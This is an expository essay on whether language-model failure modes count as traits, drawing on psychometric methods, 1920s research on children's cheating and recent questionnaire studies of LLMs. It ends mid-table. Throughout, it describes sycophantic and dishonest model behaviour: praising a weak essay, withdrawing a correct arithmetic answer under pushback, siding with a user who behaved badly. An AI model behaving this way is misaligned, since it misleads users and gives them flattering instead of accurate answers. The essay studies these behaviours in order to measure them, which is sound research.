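# When a Language Model's Failure Mode Should Be Treated as a Trait

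## What makes a failure mode a trait, and how to test for it

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to predict text, then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. These models have recurring faults, or failure modes, which researchers usually name with words for human character. They call a model sycophantic when it agrees with, praises or validates a user at the expense of accuracy or good judgment, dishonest when it states something it represents as false, and short-sighted when it gives too much weight to near-term results.

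Suppose a model gives three bad replies. A student submits a weak essay, and the model praises it. Another user insists that 17 × 6 is 112, and the model, which had correctly answered 102, withdraws its answer. A third user describes a quarrel in which they clearly behaved badly, and the model takes their side. All three replies are sycophantic, but they need not have the same cause. The praise might come from a habit of opening every response with something kind, the withdrawn answer from weak arithmetic, and the judgment about the quarrel from hearing only one side. In that case, fixing the first habit would leave the other two faults unchanged. If a single tendency to please users causes all three, then how the model responds to pushback on arithmetic should predict how it treats essays, and one fix might correct all three faults.

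Researchers already measure these behaviours with separate tests. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) lists several. BrokenMath presents mathematical problems with flawed premises, ELEPHANT tests for excessive protection of the user's self-image, and SYCON Bench records when and how often a model changes its answer over several turns. All are called sycophancy tests, but the shared name doesn't establish whether a model that does badly on one will do badly on the others.

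A trait here is a lasting tendency that appears across many situations and helps cause the behaviour seen in them. A situational error is a failure that arises from features of one kind of prompt or task and does not predict failures elsewhere. Psychologists have long disputed how far even human character consists of traits in this sense. Both terms concern a construct, which is the property a tester wants to measure rather than the test score. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) makes the same distinction for abilities. Nobody can measure a model's reasoning directly, as they could a person's height, so researchers infer it from indicators such as benchmark scores. Attributing a construct to a model does not imply that the model has an inner life. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, uses the word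 only for systematic patterns of response.

*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024), an early formal treatment, defines traits only by patterns of behaviour. A trait measure is any function that scores a set of prompts and responses, such as the percentage of questions a model answers truthfully. A trait is a particular score, and a model exhibits it more consistently the closer its scores stay to that value over repeated samples from a given set of inputs, as measured by mean squared deviation. A trait is "stationary" if earlier turns in a conversation don't change the distribution of scores, and "reflective" if the model mirrors the behaviour already in its context. Ward and colleagues started conversations with ten question-and-answer pairs of varying truthfulness. GPT-4's average truthfulness hardly changed, but it became much less consistent after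 untruthful examples, and with longer runs of untruthful examples it began to copy them.

This definition let researchers discuss character without making claims about minds, and it tied every trait to a stated set of inputs. That tie is also a weakness here, because a model that gives way on every sum in a set has a perfectly consistent trait on that set, even if it gives way nowhere else. The definition also deliberately leaves out internal causes. Telling a trait from a reliable situational error therefore requires evidence from several kinds of situation and some evidence about causes.

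### Causal traits and indexes

Psychologists have two ways of relating a construct to its indicators. In a reflective model the construct causes the indicators. *A critical review of scoring options for clinical measurement tools* writes the relation as

yᵢ = λᵢη + εᵢ

where yᵢ is the score on indicator i, η is the unobserved construct, λᵢ is the strength of its effect on that indicator, and εᵢ is error. In a formative model the arrow runs the other way, and the construct is a weighted sum of its indicators. The usual example is socioeconomic status, which combines income, education and similar facts about a person. A rise in salary raises someone's status on the index, but no inner quantity of status produced the salary. Gruijters and Fleuren (2017), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, use the image of a fire: reflective indicators are smoke, from which one estimates the size of the fire, while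 formative indicators are the fuel.

The two models imply different correlations among scores on the essay, the sum and the quarrel. If one tendency causes all three replies, language models with more of it should do worse on all three, so the scores should correlate across language models. Among language models with the same amount of the tendency, the correlations should vanish, because nothing else links the scores. An index requires neither pattern, since its parts can be unrelated or even negatively correlated.

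An index can be useful. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden note in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that the main reason to treat socioeconomic status as one variable is that it may predict something else, such as health. Similarly, a developer could count flattering reviews, abandoned sums and one-sided verdicts, weight each by the harm it does, and compare the totals for this month's model and last month's. The total would fairly summarize how much trouble users will have on those tasks, but it would not explain the trouble or give any reason to expect that less flattery will bring fewer abandoned sums.

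Statistics alone cannot establish which model is right. Gruijters and Fleuren point out that a set of scores can fit a one-cause model even if no such cause exists, just as there can be smoke without a fire. Borsboom and colleagues note that a model with one unobserved variable and a model with two can predict exactly the same correlations, in which case no amount of correlational data would distinguish them.

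### Whether the score repeats

Classical test theory treats an observed score as a true score plus random error. Reliability is the share of variation in observed scores that comes from differences in true scores, and the most direct way to estimate it is to give the test twice. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) cites reliabilities of .70 to .90 as common benchmarks for established human tests; one well-made personality inventory reaches .76 to .84 over eight weeks.

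This test-retest reliability is easy to obtain with language models, but it can be misleading. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each word. At temperature 0, a model always picks the most probable word, so a second administration gives nearly the same answers as the first and provides little evidence of a tendency. People mostly use models at other settings. Parallel-forms reliability is a more demanding check. It is the agreement between versions of a test that differ in wording or layout but keep the same meaning. Lin describes a study of moral dilemmas in which relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' apparent preferences, even though each version might have given consistent results when repeated. A bias from the training data can also repeat perfectly, since reliability concerns random error and a constant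 bias is not random.

Internal consistency asks whether the items of one test rise and fall together. Its usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. For k standardized items whose mean correlation with one another is r,

α = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

Three items with a mean correlation of .30 give an alpha of .90/1.60, or .56. Ten such items give .81, and thirty give .93, though the items are no more closely related. A hundred items with a mean correlation of only .10 still reach .92. Alpha therefore describes how reliable the total score is, and a long questionnaire can have a high alpha even when its items share rather little. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models as survey respondents, explains that alpha also assumes a single factor lies behind the items and affects them equally. A high alpha is therefore not evidence that this assumption holds.

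Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, shows that a test can have a high alpha and very little validity. Contreras wrote 300 questionnaire items about things that language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers, and gave each item 30 times to 25 models. The analysis produced five scales, with alphas of .930 to .974. People then rated samples of the same models' writing on the same five properties. The mean correlation between the models' self-reports and these ratings was .09, so the self-reports had almost nothing to do with how the models behaved, except perhaps for wordiness.

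### Factor analysis

Alpha is calculated for a set of items already chosen, whereas factor analysis looks for a small number of unobserved variables that would account for the correlations between measures. Each measure has a loading on each factor, which is λ in the equation above. When all scores are standardized and there is only one factor, the correlation between two measures should equal the product of their loadings. If the loadings are .8 for flattering an essay, .7 for giving in to the user on a sum, and .6 for siding with the user in a quarrel, the three correlations should be .56, .48 and .42.

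The three measures in the example are too few to test whether a single factor explains the correlations. With three correlations to explain and three loadings to choose, one factor can reproduce almost any three positive correlations exactly. Testing the hypothesis takes at least four measures, and in practice researchers want many more. When nearly every measure in a large set loads on one factor in the same direction, that factor is called a general factor, the best-known human example being intelligence.

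Contreras kept only items that loaded at least .40 on their main factor, so the remaining items were bound to correlate to some degree. To check the result, he compared the loadings between two halves of the runs and found a Tucker's congruence coefficient of .957 or more, where 1 means the loadings are proportional. Both halves came from the same 25 models, so their agreement shows that more runs would not change the factors, but not whether new models would. He therefore repeated the analysis, leaving out each developer's models in turn. Most of the structure remained, but the wordiness factor changed a good deal without OpenAI's four models. Lower values of the coefficient are weak evidence that factors match, since *Plausible but Not Valid* reports that random solutions can exceed .85 on a 17-item test with three factors.

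Even a stable factor may reflect only a model's tendency to answer "agree" whatever the statement. This tendency makes all items that score agreement as sycophancy correlate with one another. Psychometricians call it a response bias and have formal models for separating it from content. A simpler precaution is to write half the items so that agreement lowers the sycophancy score.

### Agreement between methods, and separation from other things

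In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) describe every test as a "trait-method unit", because a score reflects both the trait being measured and the method used to measure it. Separating the two requires measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and examining all the correlations together. A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with different methods of measuring the same construct, and discriminant validity if it is not simply measuring something else.

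They drew some of their cases from the testing of schoolchildren. In data from 1934, classmates' ratings of a child's honesty correlated .74 with their ratings of the child's courtesy and .78 with their ratings of "school drive", but only .12 with a word-association test of honesty. The classmates were evidently rating how well they thought of the child overall. In another case, three subtests of "social intelligence" correlated between .23 and .31 with one another, while each correlated between .31 and .48 with the matching subtest of an ordinary test of mental alertness. The social test mostly measured general ability, and psychologists stopped claiming that it measured a separate dimension.

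The table below applies the method to an invented example in which researchers test a group of models for two failure modes, sycophancy (S) and dishonesty (D). They measure each with a questionnaire, a multiple-choice test and human ratings of conversations. Values in parentheses are reliabilities, and bold marks values for the same failure mode measured by two different methods.

| Invented correlations | S, questionnaire | D, questionnaire | S, multiple choice | D, multiple choice | S, rated | D, rated |
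|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S, questionnaire | (.90) | | | | | |
| D, questionnaire | .70 | (.90) | | | | |
| S, multiple choice | **.25** | .20 | (.80) | | | |
| D, multiple choice | .15 | **.20** | .35 | (.80) | | |
| S, rated | **.20** | .10 | **.55** | .20 | (.75) | |
| D, rated | .10 | **.15** | .20 | **.25** | .30 | (.70) |

Under Campbell and Fiske's criteria, each bold value should be clearly above zero. It should also exceed the correlations between different failure modes measured by different methods and, as a harder test, those measured by the same method. For sycophancy, the multiple-choice test and the ratings correlate .55. This exceeds both the two correlations of .20 between sycophancy by one method and dishonesty by the other, and the correlations of .35 and .30 between the two failure modes within a method. The corresponding value for dishonesty is .25, which is lower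 than .35 and .30, so one would learn more about a dishonesty score from knowing the method than from knowing that it measured dishonesty. The questionnaire fails for both failure modes because its two scales correlate .70 with each other and at most .25 with any other measure of the same failure mode. Someone who had only the questionnaire might conclude that sycophancy and dishonesty are nearly one trait.

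Campbell and Fiske add that the pattern of correlations among traits should look alike under every method. Two failure modes give only one correlation per method, so testing for a pattern requires at least three failure modes. Correlations from a small sample are also imprecise. If the invented table came from 25 models, the 95% confidence interval would be about .20 to .78 for the .55 correlation and about −.16 to .59 for the .25 correlation. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, criticize the original procedure for offering no significance tests and for mixing true relationships with measurement error. They keep its logic but estimate each trait-method combination from several indicators and test the comparisons formally.

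Real data of this kind usually give mixed results. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) used three methods to measure six facets of personality in characters played by language models, 75 characters at a time. Agreement between methods averaged .73 and was above zero in 99% of 360 tests, but only 68% of the tests met all three of the conditions described above. On two further collections of characters, respectfulness and emotional volatility passed every test, while creative imagination and intellectual curiosity often could not be distinguished from neighbouring facets.

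Methods also have to be independent for their agreement to mean much. For the factor that Contreras calls Responsiveness, roughly the qualities of a good assistant, the models' self-reports correlated .53 with ratings by other language models and .18 with ratings by people. The models that gave the ratings had similar training to the models they rated, so both may have learned similar patterns for how a good assistant sounds. The difference between the correlations is only just significant in a sample of 25, and Contreras treats it as suggestive. Still, a researcher who used only language models as judges would have reported that the ratings supported the self-reports.

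### Correcting for unreliable scores

Random error makes two measures look less related than the underlying properties are, because it adds variation to each score and adds nothing to what they share. If the errors are independent, one can estimate the correlation between the true scores by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

r(true) = r(observed) / √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

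Suppose that flattering essays and giving in on arithmetic correlate .30 across models, and that each test has a reliability of .60. Dividing .30 by the square root of .60 × .60, which is .60, gives an estimated true correlation of .50. A weak observed correlation is therefore compatible with a moderate real one. By the same formula, a measure with a reliability of .40 cannot be expected to correlate more than √.40, about .63, with anything, even a perfect measure of the same property.

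Low correlations between benchmarks therefore prove little until someone has measured how reliable the benchmarks are. In Contreras's data, correcting for unreliability raised the correlation between self-reported and rated wordiness from .40 to .71. It barely changed the correlation for caution, on which human raters were most reliable, moving it from −.14 to −.18. The correction also magnifies sampling error, because it divides the correlation by a number less than one. The corrected figure for wordiness is still uncertain, since the uncorrected .40 had a confidence interval from −.18 to .70.

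### What counts as a person

All of these statistics come from studies in which many people take the same tests, and a correlation describes how people differ. With language models, it is less obvious what should take the place of the people. Researchers have used different models, repeated runs of one model, and one model instructed to play different characters (personas), and each choice addresses a different question.

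Different models are the closest equivalent to different people, though there are few of them and many are related. Repeated runs are easier to collect, so it is much more tempting to treat them as separate participants. Lin's review gives the example of a researcher who analyses a thousand answers from one model as if they came from a thousand participants, which makes the confidence intervals far too narrow. In a companion article, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2025) asks researchers to fix the unit of analysis in advance and to average the runs or use statistics that account for the dependence between them. Contreras weighted each of a model's 15 runs in a half-sample by 1/15, so that each of the 25 models counted as one observation.

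Another reason repeated runs cannot substitute for people is that, when every item is given in a fresh conversation, a single model's answers to different items correlate across runs only by chance, however strong its tendencies are. Its seventh answer to one item is no more related to its seventh answer to another item than to its eighth. A high average on both items describes that model, but the items correlate only when the analysis includes models with different averages.

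Personas bring variation back into a single model, and they suit questions about role-play. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* uses them to test whether agreeable characters are more sycophantic. Comparing personas shows how the model's portrayals differ. A correlation between agreeableness and flattery across personas might reflect what the model has learned about agreeable people from human writing, and the model might show neither without a persona. Simulated survey respondents can also be less differentiated than real ones. *Plausible but Not Valid* found that, on average across 37 models, 67% of the pairs of subscales that should measure different things were statistically indistinguishable in the simulated answers, compared with 4 of 12 pairs in the human sample.

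Borsboom and colleagues argue that a factor describes how individuals differ from one another, so finding a clean sycophancy factor across many models would not show that each model contains a sycophancy mechanism that produces its flattery and its abandoned sums. One may say that differences in intelligence between people cause differences in their test scores, but the analysis does not describe how Einstein, given a number series, arrives at 13. He needs memory, perception and the idea of adding the last two terms; general intelligence is not a step in the process. Two people with equal scores may have reached them by different routes.

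A pattern found between people can even reverse within a person. *Nonergodicity and Simpson’s paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control* gives an example: people who respond faster tend to be more accurate, but a person who tries to respond faster makes more mistakes. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* describes data in which fear and avoidance were positively correlated in every comparison between people, but unrelated within some individuals and negatively correlated within a few. Borsboom and colleagues also cite simulations that gave each individual a different internal structure, with one factor for some and two or more for others, yet a model with one or two factors fitted the whole population excellently.

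The philosopher Naftali Weinberger objected to this sharp a division, arguing that if an unobserved variable is a cause at all, it must be a cause within the individual. Borsboom (2017), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, replied that the objection shows how strong the assumptions are behind models that treat unobserved variables as causes. On either view, testing a supposed cause in a language model requires changing it inside one model and observing what happens.

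Language models are easier to test in this way than people. Borsboom and colleagues remark that testing whether a factor holds for an individual would require questioning the same person repeatedly and brainwashing them in between. Starting a new conversation has the same effect on a model that stores no memories. They also explain that height, unlike intelligence, causes no difficulty because differences within a person work like differences between people. Einstein in platform shoes can reach the upper shelf, just as a taller man can. Researchers can similarly alter a model by training it further on one behaviour or by adding a steering vector (a direction in the model's internal activity that makes a behaviour more or less likely), and then measure behaviours they did not target.

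### Six criteria

The tools above yield six tests of whether a failure mode deserves to count as a trait.

1. It repeats. The same model gets a similar score on another occasion, at the settings people really use, and a change of wording that keeps the meaning does not reorder the models.
2. It appears across contexts. Models that flatter weak essays more than others do also give way more on sums and side more with users in quarrels, after correction for unreliable scores.
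3. Different methods agree. Multiple-choice answers, ratings of free conversation and, where available, measurements of a model's internal activity rank the models alike, and the agreement exceeds what a shared method would produce.
4. It is distinct from capability and response bias. A model that cannot multiply may accept a wrong product for that reason alone, and one that favours option A may look sycophantic whenever A is the flattering answer. The pattern has to remain when researchers hold such things constant.
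5. Changing one expression changes the others. If training a model to criticize essays honestly also makes it stand by its sums, the two behaviours probably share a cause. The researchers have to show that the training did not simply make the model more disagreeable or less able in general.
6. It predicts new behaviour. A score obtained today forecasts failures on tasks that played no part in building the test, and does so better than the model's general ability would.

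The criteria differ in how demanding they are and in which claims they bear on. A situational error can easily meet the first, since a model may abandon correct sums every time and be faultless elsewhere. An index needs only to be repeatable and to predict whatever its users care about. Lin's workflow requires evidence from interventions on a model's internals only from researchers who claim that the model works as a human mind does, not from those who describe stable patterns of behaviour. A trait, as defined here, involves a cause as well as a pattern. A failure mode that meets every criterion except the fifth is a dependable regularity among models, but its cause in any one model has yet to be found.

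## Cheating among schoolchildren and the dispute over human traits

American educators in the 1920s disagreed about whether schools could teach honesty as a general quality. Most believed that a child who learned to be honest in class would also be honest at home and later in business. Psychologists around Edward Thorndike at Columbia University suspected that children learned separate habits for separate circumstances. One of them, Mark May, told a conference in 1928 that habits transfer only between situations that share elements, as Fairchild (2006) recounts in a doctoral thesis on the dispute. By then May and Hugh Hartshorne were directing the Character Education Inquiry, the first large test of whether dishonesty is a single trait.

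Their volume on deceit, published that year, covers 10,865 pupils from 23 groups, including private schools for wealthy families, a village school and an orphanage. Each pupil spent about four hours on the tests. Hartshorne and May wanted the tests to resemble ordinary school life closely enough that no child would suspect anything, and to measure how much each child cheated as well as whether they did.

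Few existing methods met that standard. To detect copying, the researchers gave neighbouring pupils slightly different versions of a test, so that anyone who copied would copy wrong answers. The results were too ambiguous to interpret, and they abandoned the method. A better method was to collect finished papers, record every answer, and return them with an answer key for pupils to mark their own work. Any answer that no longer matched the record had been changed. In another test, children solved a wooden puzzle with their eyes shut. The odds of succeeding three times in a row without looking were 1 in 4,096, so a child who managed three in a row had almost certainly peeked. To test for stealing, an examiner handed out numbered boxes of puzzles. Each box contained a dime that seemed to belong to a puzzle the class was not using, and the examiner later checked which boxes came back without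 it.

The full battery had 22 chances to cheat in classroom work, four in athletic contests, two in party games and one in work done at home. It also included two chances to steal money, one to steal small items, and 46 questions that a child could answer falsely. Some of these questions were about whether the child had cheated on the other tests.

Later accounts usually give the average correlation between two of the tests as about .23, though some round it to .20. A child who cheated on one test was therefore only slightly more likely than others to cheat on the next. Hartshorne and May concluded that neither honesty nor deceit was a unified trait. Under their "doctrine of specificity", a child's conduct depends on the situation, on what the child has learned in similar situations, and on whether the child sees what the act implies. They inferred that urging children to be honest did not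 necessarily change what they did, and that schools should give them regular practice in particular honest acts.

The average correlation of .23 is small, but if conduct were wholly specific to each situation, it should have been near zero, at least for tests with little in common. In a sample of 1,000 pupils, a correlation of .23 would have a 95% confidence interval of about .17 to .29. Roger Burton's *Generality of honesty reconsidered* (1963) reanalyzed the data and found a modest common factor. If a single factor lay behind all the tests and affected them equally, an average correlation of .23 would imply a loading of √.23, or about .48, for each test. The factor would then account for 23% of the variation in each test, and the particular situation and error would account for the other 77%.

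Burton's factor may not be honesty, either. Hartshorne and May found that more intelligent children cheated less. A pupil who knows most of the answers has little reason to alter a paper, so differences in ability could produce some of the correlation between classroom tests, though they would explain much less about which children kept the dime.

### Mischel's challenge

In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), the psychologist Walter Mischel extended the argument to personality in general. According to David Funder's textbook chapter *The Person-Situation Debate*, the book's central claim was that correlations between a personality measure and behaviour, or between behaviour in one situation and another, seldom exceed .30, or .40 at most. Mischel allowed a possible exception for intelligence. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one measure that the other accounts for,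 so .30 corresponds to 9% and .40 to 16%. Mischel's followers, who became known as situationists, argued that situations therefore matter more than traits, and that people are wrong to explain one another's conduct by character.

Mischel did not deny that people differ in their dispositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* notes that hardly any sceptics ever did. *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency* reports that by 1979 he was writing that behaviour is substantially stable over time but only slightly consistent across situations.

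The philosopher John Doris later based an argument about virtue on the same distinction between stability and consistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) illustrates it with temperance. Someone who eats moderately at restaurants week after week shows stability. To show consistency, the same person must also eat moderately at home and at airports, and drink moderately. Doris accepted that people have "local" traits, such as moderation when eating at home, and doubted only that most people have global ones. A child who alters answer sheets all year but never steals would have a local trait.

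### Averaging over many acts

Seymour Epstein replied that Mischel's critics and supporters had both been looking at units of behaviour that were too small, because a single act is usually too unreliable and too narrow to measure a broad disposition. Whether a boy alters his answers on a given day depends on his mood, how hard the test was, and whether he thinks the proctor is watching. Over many occasions these influences tend to cancel out, leaving whatever is constant about him.

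The principle was already old. Buss and Craik's *Act Frequency Approach* (1983) notes that it underlies the Spearman-Brown formula, which gives the reliability of a composite score and has the same form as the formula for alpha. They treated a trait as a tally of acts. A person who has performed more dominant acts than another over some period counts as more dominant, and one should expect the difference to continue.

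Applied to the cheating tests, with an average correlation of .23, the formula gives the following reliability for ten tests together:

(10 × .23) / (1 + 9 × .23) = 2.30 / 3.07 = .75

A child's average on ten tests should therefore correlate about .75 with the same child's average on ten others of the same general kind. The table gives the expected correlation for other numbers of tests, assuming every test correlates .23 with every other.

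| Tests averaged | Correlation with the average of equally many new tests | Correlation with one new test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .23 | .23 |
| 5 | .60 | .37 |
| 10 | .75 | .42 |
| 20 | .86 | .44 |
| No limit | 1.00 | .48 |

The middle column approaches 1, but the right-hand column stops at .48. Even perfect knowledge of a child's general tendency to cheat would not allow a better prediction than that for a single test, because cheating on any one test depends mostly on other things. Mischel's ceiling of .40 is close to what one would expect if people had a real but weak general tendency and researchers predicted one act at a time.

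If scores follow a normal distribution, these figures imply that a child who cheats more than a classmate on one test has about a 57% chance of cheating more than that classmate on another, hardly better than a coin toss. If the child has the higher average on ten tests, the chance of also having the higher average on ten new ones is about 77%.

The result also depends on which tests are averaged. If researchers give one answer-key test ten times and one stealing test ten times, each average will reliably measure its own kind of dishonesty, but the correlation between the two may not rise much. If a single administration of each test had a reliability of .60, removing all the random error would raise a correlation of .23 only to .23/.60, or .38. The .75 in the example comes from averaging different tests, which cancels the peculiarities of each situation as well as the random error. Mischel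 could therefore accept everything Epstein showed about repeated occasions and still doubt that behaviour carries over from one situation to another. Epstein also warned that inappropriate averaging loses information and can lower both reliability and validity.

### Whether .40 is small

Other defenders of traits accepted Mischel's ceiling for the sake of argument but denied that it was low. Funder converts correlations into rates of correct predictions. A correlation of .40 gives 70% correct predictions, compared with 50% by chance. That improvement could save an employer a good deal of money when choosing whom to put through an expensive training programme. The conversion assumes that both the prediction and the outcome fall into two equal groups, such as success and failure. For scores that vary continuously, like Anna's and Ben's, a correlation of .40 puts two people in the right order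 about 63% of the time, which is less impressive but still useful.

Funder and Daniel Ozer also asked in 1983 how well situations predict behaviour. They converted into correlations the results of famous experiments that psychologists had cited as proof of the power of situations. The number of bystanders correlated −.38 with whether a person helped someone in trouble, and being in a hurry correlated −.39. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which an experimenter told people to give what they believed were painful electric shocks, the victim's isolation correlated .42 with obedience. A later review of social psychology put the typical effect of a situation at only .21. These figures undercut the inference that situations must predict behaviour strongly because traits predict it weakly. They don't measure the total influence of situations, since each experiment varied only one or two features.

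Experiments like these also leave open whether people keep their rank relative to one another across situations, which Funder calls relative consistency. In another study, from 1969, participants heard a crash and a woman's cries from the next room. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 70% of those who were alone tried to help, but only 7% of those sitting with a stranger who did nothing. The stranger's presence changed the average, but because the two figures come from different participants, they don't show whether the people most inclined to help when alone were also the most inclined to help in company. Traits in the sense of relative consistency are compatible with very large effects of the situation. Nearly everyone talks more at a party than in a queue at a government office, but the most talkative guest is probably also the most talkative person in the queue.

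### Patterns and distributions

By the 1980s many psychologists had abandoned situationism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes all the mainstream parties today as "interactionist", meaning that they explain behaviour by the person and the situation together. Psychologists still had to explain what is stable in a person whose behaviour varies so much. Two influential answers treat the variation as part of personality.

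Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, proposed that people differ in which beliefs, expectations, feelings and goals come to mind most readily, and in how these affect one another and respond to features of a situation. These differences give each person a characteristic set of if-then patterns, in which a particular situation leads to a particular behavior. Hartshorne and May's battery measured lying to escape disapproval separately from lying to win approval, a distinction that shows how this might work. One child might deny every misdeed to a teacher but never boast, while another owns up to everything but invents triumphs to impress friends. These children could tell the same number of lies, and across a class of such children the two kinds of lying might be uncorrelated or even negatively correlated. Anyone who knew each child's pattern could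 still predict quite well when that child would lie.

Mischel and Shoda take predictable variation between situations to be part of what distinguishes one person from another. On their theory, children's behavior may be quite orderly even when their scores correlate weakly between situations. To test this, researchers have to observe each child at least twice in each situation and check that the same profile of highs and lows returns, because with enough situations any child's scores will show some profile by chance.

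William Fleeson's answer, which he later developed with Eranda Jayawickreme into whole trait theory, starts from momentary states. A state has the same content as a trait but lasts minutes or hours, such as being frank in one conversation. Researchers ask people several times a day, over days or weeks, how they are behaving, and plot the answers. The resulting distribution is the descriptive side of a person's trait. Most people's distributions are wide, so a generally truthful person is sometimes evasive, but the averages are stable from one period to another and differ reliably between people.

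Suppose one person is honest on 90% of occasions and another on 70%, and that occasions are independent. If an observer sees each of them once, they will behave alike 66% of the time, and 7% of the time the less honest person will look more honest. After seeing each of them on a hundred occasions, the observer will almost never rank them wrongly.

A distribution only summarizes behaviour, so whole trait theory adds an explanation in which people become more or less truthful as their goals and opportunities change. This brings the theory close to Mischel and Shoda's, although Fleeson keeps the average, which they regard as incomplete. People may also differ in how much their behaviour varies. Xi (2023), in *Consistent Across Situations?*, followed people intensively over time and found that some were more consistent than others. A person's degree of consistency was similar across situations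 for behaviour related to extraversion and neuroticism, but not for behaviour related to agreeableness or conscientiousness. How well an average predicts someone's behaviour may therefore depend on the person and the trait.

Whether honesty is a trait also depends on what one wants to predict. A teacher who has caught a pupil altering an answer sheet has learned very little about whether that pupil will keep a dime found in a puzzle box. Each pupil's results on ten varied honesty tests would improve the guess about the dime only moderately, but the teacher could use them to predict with fair confidence which pupils will cheat more over the next ten.

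## Personality questionnaires given to language models

Psychologists usually measure personality with self-report questionnaires, in which people rate how well statements such as "I worry about things" describe them. This takes much less effort than staging situations, as Hartshorne and May did when they used wooden puzzles, planted dimes and about four hours with each pupil to measure dishonesty. Many researchers now give the same questionnaires to language models. Most use inventories of the Big Five, the broad traits of openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a proneness to worry and low mood). If the answers revealed traits, a developer could find out how a new model will behave without staging any situations. The answers would have to stay consistent under trivial changes to the questionnaire, depend on what the items say, and match what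 the model does elsewhere.

### Reordered and reworded questions

Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, tested the stability of such answers with a framework called PERSIST. They gave 25 open models, with 1 billion to 685 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), a 44-item Big Five inventory and a 27-item test of manipulativeness, narcissism and callousness, both using ratings from 1 to 5. The researchers shuffled the questions into 250 random orders and prepared 100 paraphrases of each question, which produced over two million measurements. In most experiments they set the temperature to 0 and kept earlier questions and answers in the conversation, so question order could affect an answer only through that earlier text.

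Reordering the questions changed the models' ratings. Even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, ratings of the same item had a standard deviation of over 0.3 points. Larger models were only somewhat more consistent than smaller ones. In the four models with at least 50 billion parameters, paraphrasing the questions added variation beyond that caused by reordering. Keeping the earlier questions in the conversation made those four models more consistent but made the 19 smaller ones much less consistent.

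Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering generally varied more from run to run, apparently because they produced different justifications each time. Most of them also assigned a higher probability to whatever answer they gave, so a model's confidence in an answer did not indicate whether it would repeat it. To test whether the instability came from asking software about human life, Tosato and colleagues rewrote the items, changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", for example. They found the new questionnaires no more stable.

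Whether 0.3 points is a lot depends on how much models differ from one another. If their true ratings of an item have a standard deviation of 0.5, the item's reliability is .25/(.25 + .09), or .74, which is respectable for a single question. Averaging several items would improve on this, as Epstein argued for people, unless an early answer shifts all the later ones in the same direction. Contreras, who put every item in a fresh conversation, found that models' scale scores from one half of the runs correlated at least .965 with those from the other half. Models' self-descriptions can thus be highly repeatable when nothing precedes the question, but less so in the middle of a questionnaire. The PERSIST results are a good reason not to trust a single administration. Tosato and colleagues also suggest that current models may lack the foundations for consistent behaviour, but questionnaire ratings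 cannot establish that.

Some of the repeatability comes from training. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared six open models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. After training, Big Five scores varied 40% less, and the relations between traits were more like those in people. For example, higher neuroticism went with lower self-control, a relation that was not reliable before the training. These changes might reflect a personality taking shape or only a consistent way of filling in questionnaires.

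### Agreement whatever the item says

Even perfectly stable answers may reflect nothing but response bias. To find out how much of it there is in language models, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, treat each answer as the sum of a trait, a directional bias and noise:

xᵢⱼ = m + kⱼ(θᵢ − m) + bᵢ + εᵢⱼ

Here xᵢⱼ is respondent i's answer to item j, m is the midpoint of the scale, θᵢ is the respondent's level of the trait, bᵢ is their tendency to answer towards one end of the scale regardless of the item's content, and εᵢⱼ is noise. The value of kⱼ is +1 for a forward-worded item, where agreement indicates more of the trait, and −1 for a reverse-worded item, where agreement indicates less.

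Two respondents answer a questionnaire on a five-point scale with a midpoint of 3. One is a worrier, with a neuroticism of 4 and no bias. The other is average, with a neuroticism of 3, but has a bias that adds a point to every answer. Both give a 4 to "I worry about things", so no number of forward-worded items would distinguish them. But the worrier gives a 2 to "I keep my cool", while the biased respondent gives it another 4. Half the difference between the two answers is the trait's distance from the midpoint, which is 1 for the worrier and 0 for the biased respondent. Half their sum, minus the midpoint, is the bias, which is 0 for the worrier and 1 for the biased respondent.

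The same logic works for a whole group. Leaving out noise, a respondent's average answer is F = θ + b on forward-worded items and R = 2m − θ + b on reverse-worded ones. The trait enters these averages with opposite signs and the bias with the same sign. In the covariance across respondents, the cross terms cancel, which leaves

Cov(F, R) = σ²(bias) − σ²(trait)

where σ² is the variance between respondents. If people who agree with the forward-worded items tend to disagree with the reverse-worded ones, the covariance is negative and the group differs mainly in the trait. If the same respondents agree with both, it is positive and the group differs mainly in bias. When trait and bias are independent and the averages contain little noise, the share of variation due to bias is (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation between F and R.

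Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item Big Five inventory to 56 models, presenting each item in a fresh conversation, and compared the models' answers with those of 20,993 people. The table shows the correlations between forward- and reverse-worded items.

| Trait | 56 models | 20,993 people |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | +.73 | −.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +.64 | −.74 |
| Extraversion | +.81 | −.75 |
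| Agreeableness | +.61 | −.69 |
| Neuroticism | +.68 | −.82 |

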